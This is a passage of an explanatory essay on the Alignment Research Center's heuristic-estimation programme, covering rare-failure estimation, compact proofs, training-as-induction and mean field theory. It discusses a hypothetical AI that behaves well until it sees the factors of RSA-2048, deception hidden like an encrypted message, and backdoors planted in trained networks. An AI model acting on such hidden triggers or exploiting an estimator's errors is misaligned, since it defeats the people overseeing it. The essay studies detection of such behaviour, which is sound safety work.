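The last objection is that an estimate can be correct and still useless. Christiano once imagined an AI that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number with 617 digits, chosen because multiplying its two factors is easy but finding them is extremely hard. Once someone presents the factors, the AI can check them immediately. Each factor has about 1,024 binary digits, so a random guess of that length is right with a probability of around

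$$2^{-1024}\approx 6\times10^{-309}$$

Even a perfect estimate of the danger would be about this small, so training the model to reduce it would have no effect, because the signal would be lost among ordinary errors. A proof that the model never misbehaves would avoid this problem, since a single bad input makes the claim false, however unlikely that input is.

ARC's researchers accepted the objection and said they would need more sophisticated methods, or anomaly detection, which does not depend on how likely a trigger is. Hilton has since suggested describing the distribution indirectly. For example, one might ask for the failure rate on inputs whose hash begins with many zeros, even without being able to produce any. Asking about inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048 would make a failure triggered by those factors likely instead of astronomically rare. But someone would first have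 to think of that kind of trigger or find it in the weights.

### What changed Dmitry Vaintrob's mind

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC in 2024, made the more fundamental criticism that ARC was trying to merge logic and statistics, which he thought have no common theory. Number theorists use statistical guesses, for example about twin primes, but he thought this showed only that simple models often work. Similarly, chemistry and information theory both apply to DNA, but that doesn't make them parts of one larger theory.

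A conversation with Scott Aaronson in early 2025 convinced him that he had overlooked the role of the no-coincidence principle. If a circuit has a property that would be wildly unlikely by chance, we can ask what kind of circuit would make that property unsurprising. The answer may involve both proof and statistics, and a full account of why circuits have surprising properties would have to cover both. One circuit might always output 0 for the logical reason that it searches a limited range for counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis and there are none. Another might output mostly 1s because its last layer contains more OR gates than AND gates, which is a statistical explanation.

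Vaintrob now regards this as a real and interesting question, but he still expects any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle to fail because of Gödel's theorems or cryptography. He also doubts that heuristic arguments will be much use against deception hidden as thoroughly as an encrypted message. His change of mind therefore supports the research programme more than the safety claims that the programme is supposed to produce.

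### ARC's plan in 2026

ARC's plan, as Winer describes it, is to turn the structure detected during training into advice for an estimator. The estimator would use this advice and a description of the inputs the model will receive to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and developers would then train the model to lower that estimate. Winer thinks the most neglected part is deciding what counts as a catastrophe, or more generally what behaviour to reward.

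Training against the estimate is far more likely to exploit its errors than consulting it would be. Suppose that one candidate network in 10,000 is truly safe, that one in 1,000 is dangerous in a way the estimator overlooks, and that the estimator correctly rejects all the others. A developer who picks a network with a low estimate will choose a dangerous one ten times out of eleven. If the developer used a sound proof instead, every network that passed would have the proved property, however many the developer tried. Winer therefore requires an estimator that remains reliable when networks are trained against it, and none exists yet.

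Christiano describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the regularity. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain the patterns they discover, doing both by hand. Training finds far more complicated patterns automatically, so a similar automatic search might be able to explain them, though he puts the chance of this below 50%.

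He presents the work as a backup. He estimates a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI systems will stop working before AI is broadly superhuman, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before then. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

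## What the comparison with proof still contributes

ARC's researchers have given up guarantees about individual networks, but they still borrow much from proof. They designed the heuristic estimator as an analogue of the proof checker, they describe their plan for trained networks as a kind of mathematical induction, and their main result on random networks is a theorem. Some of these parallels are stronger than others.

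### Proof as the limiting case

A logician may ask whether a formula is true for every setting of its inputs. Christiano and colleagues regard the question of how often it is true for random inputs as a natural generalisation. A proof then covers the extreme case where the answer is 100%.

One of their examples is a circuit with three input bits, whose last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two earlier gates does. Presuming independence throughout, one estimates that each of the earlier gates outputs 1 with probability 3/8, and that the whole circuit does so with probability

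$$2\times\tfrac38\times\tfrac58\approx47\%$$

The true figure is 25%, because the two gates share an input. Running the circuit on all eight possible inputs proves that figure. Given that proof, an estimator that respects proofs must return 25%, whatever other arguments it receives.

The requirement is weaker than it sounds because it covers only the proofs that people have supplied, which for a large network may be vacuous. Meeting it also doesn't make an estimator sensible. Neyman's algorithm meets it but still changes its answer in response to uninformative arguments. Cumulant propagation, the method behind ARC's best results, violates it.

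ARC's newer standard, matching sampling, contains no such requirement. Cumulant methods can give a probability below 0 or above 1, but this is easy to repair under that standard. Moving the final answer to the nearest value that a proof allows can't increase the error, because the true value lies in the allowed range. This breaks linearity, which Christiano and colleagues wanted to keep in 2022, but linearity matters less to someone who only wants one accurate number. A proof can then set the range, and a heuristic argument can provide an estimate within it. This helps little with rare failures, because an estimate of $10^{-9}$ and a true rate of $10^{-4}$ would both lie well within any range that anyone can currently prove for a large network.

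Sometimes a proof leaves an estimate unchanged but makes it much harder to overturn. In the Alignment Research Center's overview of June 2026, Winer considers what share of the numbers below $2^{30}$ have an even number of prime factors. The estimate is 50% if one assumes that even and odd counts are equally likely and that the counts of different numbers are unrelated. Mathematicians proved long ago that even and odd counts are equally common in the long run. Winer noted that the second assumption was unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. In November, according to Aaronson, Levent Alpöge gave a computer-checked proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which includes the Riemann hypothesis. It follows that the share approaches 50% about as fast as it would for coin tosses. The estimate is still 50%, but nobody can now overturn it by finding a relation between the counts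 that makes the share approach 50% much more slowly.

### How compact proofs grade an interpretation

Interpretability researchers often disagree about what a network is doing. For example, two teams published incompatible explanations of the networks that combine rearrangements, and both looked plausible. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi look to the philosophy of science for reasons to prefer one explanation over another. These reasons, which they call explanatory virtues, include accuracy, simplicity, the ability to explain several things at once, success on new data and appeal to general laws.

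Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the list of virtues to four methods. Three of them produce explanations: grouping similar inputs, splitting a network's internal state into a few active features, and tracing a behaviour to particular components. The fourth, compact proofs, is used to grade explanations obtained by other means. A tighter guaranteed bound indicates a more accurate explanation, and less computation indicates a simpler one. One explanation is better than another if it gives a tighter bound for the same computation, or the same bound for less. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that compact proofs take many of the virtues into account and call the method promising.

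They also borrow an idea from the physicist David Deutsch, that a good explanation is hard to vary. In their version, an explanation $E$ has this virtue if every small change to it lowers

$$\log \text{Acc}(E)-k(E)$$

where $\text{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data and $k(E)$ is its complexity. With both terms in bits, this is total surprise with the sign reversed, so surprise accounting and the philosophers' criterion reward the same thing. They also share a weakness. As with the OR gate in ARC's circuit that always outputs TRUE, an incomplete explanation may count as hard to vary although a much better one exists further away.

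A different weakness of compact proofs is that an interpretation's grade depends partly on the skill of whoever writes the proof. For the transformers that pick the largest number, a single algebraic trick raised one bound from nearly zero to 63% without changing the interpretation. A low grade is therefore only weak evidence against an interpretation, though a high grade is strong evidence that it captures what matters for accuracy.

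The grade also covers only one measure of performance on one distribution of inputs, so it does not improve when an explanation accounts for several behaviours of the same network. It measures simplicity by computation, which may not match what people find simple. An AI prover might one day produce a short, tight proof that nobody can follow, and the network would then have an excellent grade even though no person understood it.

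Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger networks. ARC's comparison with sampling is a possible substitute, since it also measures how much accuracy a method delivers for a given amount of computation, and it doesn't become vacuous as networks grow. But grading a method this way takes many networks or many questions, because a single estimate, unlike a single non-vacuous bound, can be right by luck.

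### Training as a proof by induction

A proof by induction shows that a statement holds in the first case, and that whenever it holds in one case it also holds in the next. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proposes to treat training similarly. Every network starts with random weights, so the result on wide random networks is part of the base case. The statement to carry forward is that the estimator, given the current advice, is accurate for the current weights. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the advice after each training step to keep the estimator accurate.

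The advice is empty at the start of training. As training proceeds, some relations among many neurons become important, and the advice would specify which ones to track. Each update to the advice should take about as long as the training step, which is one reason ARC wants the advice to be no longer than the weights. ARC's researchers expect updating the advice to be much harder than the base case.

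The analogy hides a difficulty, because a mathematical induction passes on an exact statement and this one would pass on an approximate one. Suppose each update multiplies the error by 1.00001. After a million training steps, the error has grown by a factor of

$$1.00001^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx e^{10}\approx 22{,}000$$

The update algorithm would therefore have to correct old errors as well as avoid new ones. There is a modest precedent in work that Wu and colleagues mention. In 2022, Fischer and colleagues trained small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits by passing means and covariances through the network instead of individual images. Low-order statistics can evidently guide training in a small model, but this doesn't show that anyone can keep track of the higher-order relations that arise in a large one.

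### Advice as a compressed description

ARC's main idea about the form of the advice is that structure makes things compressible. For example, a table of weights might have 1,000 identical rows of 1,000 numbers. An estimate made by treating the rows as unrelated would be badly wrong. But a short program can produce the table by listing one row and repeating it, and anyone who reads the program can see that the rows are identical.

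The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* turns this into a plan. A network is efficiently compressible if a much shorter program can construct it in time proportional to the network's size. ARC would first look for an estimator that works without advice on every network that isn't efficiently compressible. For any other network, the estimator would receive the short program as advice, check that it constructs the network, and then analyse the program instead.

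Compression alone is a crude measure of structure, because most of a network's weights may be noise that no program can shorten. Winer therefore uses a concept called sophistication. One way to describe a string of digits is to describe a set that contains it and then specify which member it is. The string's sophistication is the length of the shortest program for a set in which the string looks like a random member. A random string has almost no sophistication, since "all strings of this length" is already such a set. For a network, the advice would describe the set, and the estimator could treat the actual weights as a random draw from it. This would turn a problem about one peculiar network into a problem about typical networks, the kind ARC has been able to solve.

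ARC's doubt about this plan is that a network might begin by applying a one-way function (easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse) to its own weights. Suppose it applies a hash function $H$ to its weights $\theta$ and uses $H(\theta)$ in all later calculations. Someone who tries about a billion values of $\theta$ can find one for which $H(\theta)$ begins with 30 zeros. The weights look random, and no short, fast program constructs them. But the numbers the network uses after hashing have a pattern, and the estimator needs information about that pattern.

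ARC suggests that the advice may have to compress $H(\theta)$ instead of $\theta$. This would require a rule for choosing which of a network's many intermediate quantities to compress. A milder form of the problem occurs in ordinary networks, even though they don't hash their weights. In the transformers that pick the largest number, the copying table has an obvious pattern, but Gross and colleagues found no usable pattern in the matrices that are multiplied to produce it.

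### Theorems about estimators

The theorem behind a compact proof holds for every network of a given design. The theorem of Wu and colleagues on wide random networks is about an average over networks instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\big(G(\theta,\varepsilon)_i-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]_i\big)^2\Big]=O(\varepsilon^2)$$

Here $G(\theta,\varepsilon)_i$ is the estimate for output $i$ of the network with weights $\theta$, and $O(\varepsilon^2)$ means at most some constant $C$ times $\varepsilon^2$. The result is possible because it concerns an average over networks instead of every network.

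The algorithm examines one network and estimates its average output over inputs, which physicists call a quenched average. An annealed average, taken over the weights as well as the inputs, would be zero here and give no information about any single network. Only the error guarantee involves many networks. It implies that at most 1% of random networks can have an error larger than $10\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, but gives no way to tell which ones.

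The theorem is also about networks getting wider with the number of layers fixed. It doesn't guarantee that more computation will bring the estimate for a given network ever closer to the truth, as more sampling always does. Wu and colleagues list the case where width stays fixed and the permitted error shrinks as an open problem.

For trained networks the theorem guarantees practically nothing. If a selection process makes no network more than $K$ times as likely as a random draw would, the average squared error can grow by at most a factor of $K$. Keeping the best of a million random networks gives a $K$ of one million. For ARC's ten-weight network, where training seems to have narrowed down the weights by about 40 bits, $K$ is around $10^{12}$, and for a large model it would be astronomically larger. Tests have the same problem when the inputs change after testing, but here the weights,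 rather than the inputs, no longer come from the distribution for which the guarantee holds.

ARC's "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle is meant to close this gap. It averages the error over the random choices made during training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Such a theorem would cover the networks that developers actually produce. If a developer trained one network with genuinely random choices, there would be at most a 1% chance of an error more than ten times the typical size. If a developer trained 50 networks and kept a favourite, the theorem would guarantee only that this chance was at most 50%, because each of the 50 could have up to a 1% chance of such an error and the favourite might be one that had it.

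Theorems about estimators have a practical advantage over proofs about networks. One theorem applies to every network of a given design, so nobody has to prove it again after retraining. It is also an ordinary mathematical statement, of the kind AI systems have become very good at proving and checking.

### Where an estimate is unlike a proof

A valid proof stays valid, but a single new observation can reverse a heuristic conclusion, as it did for sums of two cubes. Anyone who relies on a heuristic estimate, unlike someone who relies on a proof, therefore needs to know how hard people have looked for relations that would change it.

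One might still trust a method because its past estimates have been good. Christiano and colleagues note that people would come to trust heuristic arguments this way, and that existing theories of logical uncertainty, which assign probabilities to unproved statements, would justify trust on the same basis. But a track record is inductive evidence, and relying on it means assuming that new networks resemble old ones, much as testers assume that untried inputs resemble tried ones.

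An estimate also lacks a certificate that a stranger could check. The clearest case is ARC's unlucky network, which a developer picked from a million random ones because its average output was the highest. Suppose each network takes a 20-bit input and its outputs behave like coin tosses. A typical network's average then differs from 0.5 by about 0.0005, while the highest average among a million networks is about 0.5024. An estimator that runs this network on half of its inputs and assumes 0.5 for the rest is off by about 0.0012. Sampling with the same number of runs is more accurate, with a typical error of only 0.0007. If the advice reveals how the developer picked the network, the estimator can correct for the selection and be more accurate than sampling.

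However, nothing in the weights confirms that advice. Checking it would require repeating the search or running the network on all its inputs, which would make the advice unnecessary. Compression doesn't help either, because the short program that produces this network has to search through a million candidates and is far too slow. ARC's explaining algorithm would have had access to the selection as it happened, but an outside auditor would not. A developer could falsely claim that an ordinary network was the safest of a million, and the estimator would lower its estimate accordingly.

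In an interactive proof, a powerful prover answers a weak checker's questions to convince it of claims whose ordinary proofs are exponentially long. The prover may need exponential computation to do this. Christiano and colleagues describe heuristic estimators as a type of interactive proof with very weak guarantees, which they hope will work with provers that could realistically exist.

### The comparison with physics

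Physicists have never had certificates of this kind, and their estimates are very often right. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano compares neural networks to simulated billiard balls, random logic puzzles and prime numbers. Experiments on such systems often surprise people at first, but in nearly every case someone has eventually found an analysis that roughly agrees with the results. Machine learning is the exception so far. People can measure how often GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, solves a certain kind of maths problem, but nobody can predict the rate from its weights. Christiano believes that the model is more complicated than the other examples but not different in kind. He expects that if someone did understand it, their predictions would agree with experiment as well as estimates in physics and number theory do.

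Vaintrob, who came to accept that ARC is asking a real question, uses physics differently. In *Mean field sequence*, he and a colleague argue that every interpretation relies on an idealised model that people understand and that the real network approximately follows. Progress then means collecting more such models, each suited to certain networks, and doesn't require a universal estimator.

They take their own models from mean field theory, which treats neurons somewhat like particles in a gas. Each neuron responds to a background, which is the combined effect of all the others. In a solution, the neurons' responses to the background must add up to that same background. To illustrate this, they trained a wide two-layer network and then separately trained 2,048 new neurons, each reacting only to the finished network's background. Together, the new neurons had the same distribution as the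 original ones and performed about as well. With an unsuitable background, the distributions did not match.

The theory's best result concerns addition on a clock, the task that Yip and colleagues studied. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel worked out the statistical distribution of the trained weights in a two-layer network. Their calculation yielded both the trigonometric method that such networks use and the amount of training data at which the network stops memorising and starts to generalise. They derived the distribution for infinitely wide networks and then showed that it also holds at large realistic widths, though for an idealised form of learning. ARC's compressed advice would need this kind of distribution, one from which trained weights look like a random draw. But mean field theory works best for shallow networks, and Vaintrob expects it to be less useful for mechanisms that depend strongly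 on depth.

Physics is a better guide than proof to how people might come to understand a network, but a worse guide to whether they can trust it. Physicists check an approximation by experiment under the conditions that interest them. Training selects networks for passing tests, whereas nothing selected the laws of nature to pass physicists' experiments. An idealised model could agree with a network in every experiment and still omit a branch that no experiment activated. A theory of typical trained networks would also miss a backdoor planted in one of them.

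### Where real proofs are still worth having

For small networks and narrow questions, a proof can expose mistakes that sampling misses. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) studies explanations of single decisions. An explanation is sufficient if the input features it names, such as certain pixels, fix the network's answer whatever the other features are. Two widely used methods, Anchors and SIS, look for such features and test them by sampling the rest. They were faster than a method that verifies sufficiency, but at most 25% of their explanations were sufficient. The verified method saves work by reasoning about a smaller, simplified version of the network and adding detail where necessary. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks provable guarantees for a related task, the automated search for the network components that produce a behaviour.

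Proofs are also useful when a developer selects or trains networks to pass a check, since no amount of selection can make a false claim provable. They could also help test heuristic estimators. ARC usually judges an estimate by comparing it with billions of sample runs, which can't confirm that a failure rate is $10^{-15}$ or zero. In a small network, a verifier can prove that no failure exists in a given region of inputs, or find inputs that cause one. Researchers could run an estimator on networks with proven absence of failures and on networks with known failures, and check whether its estimates distinguish the two.
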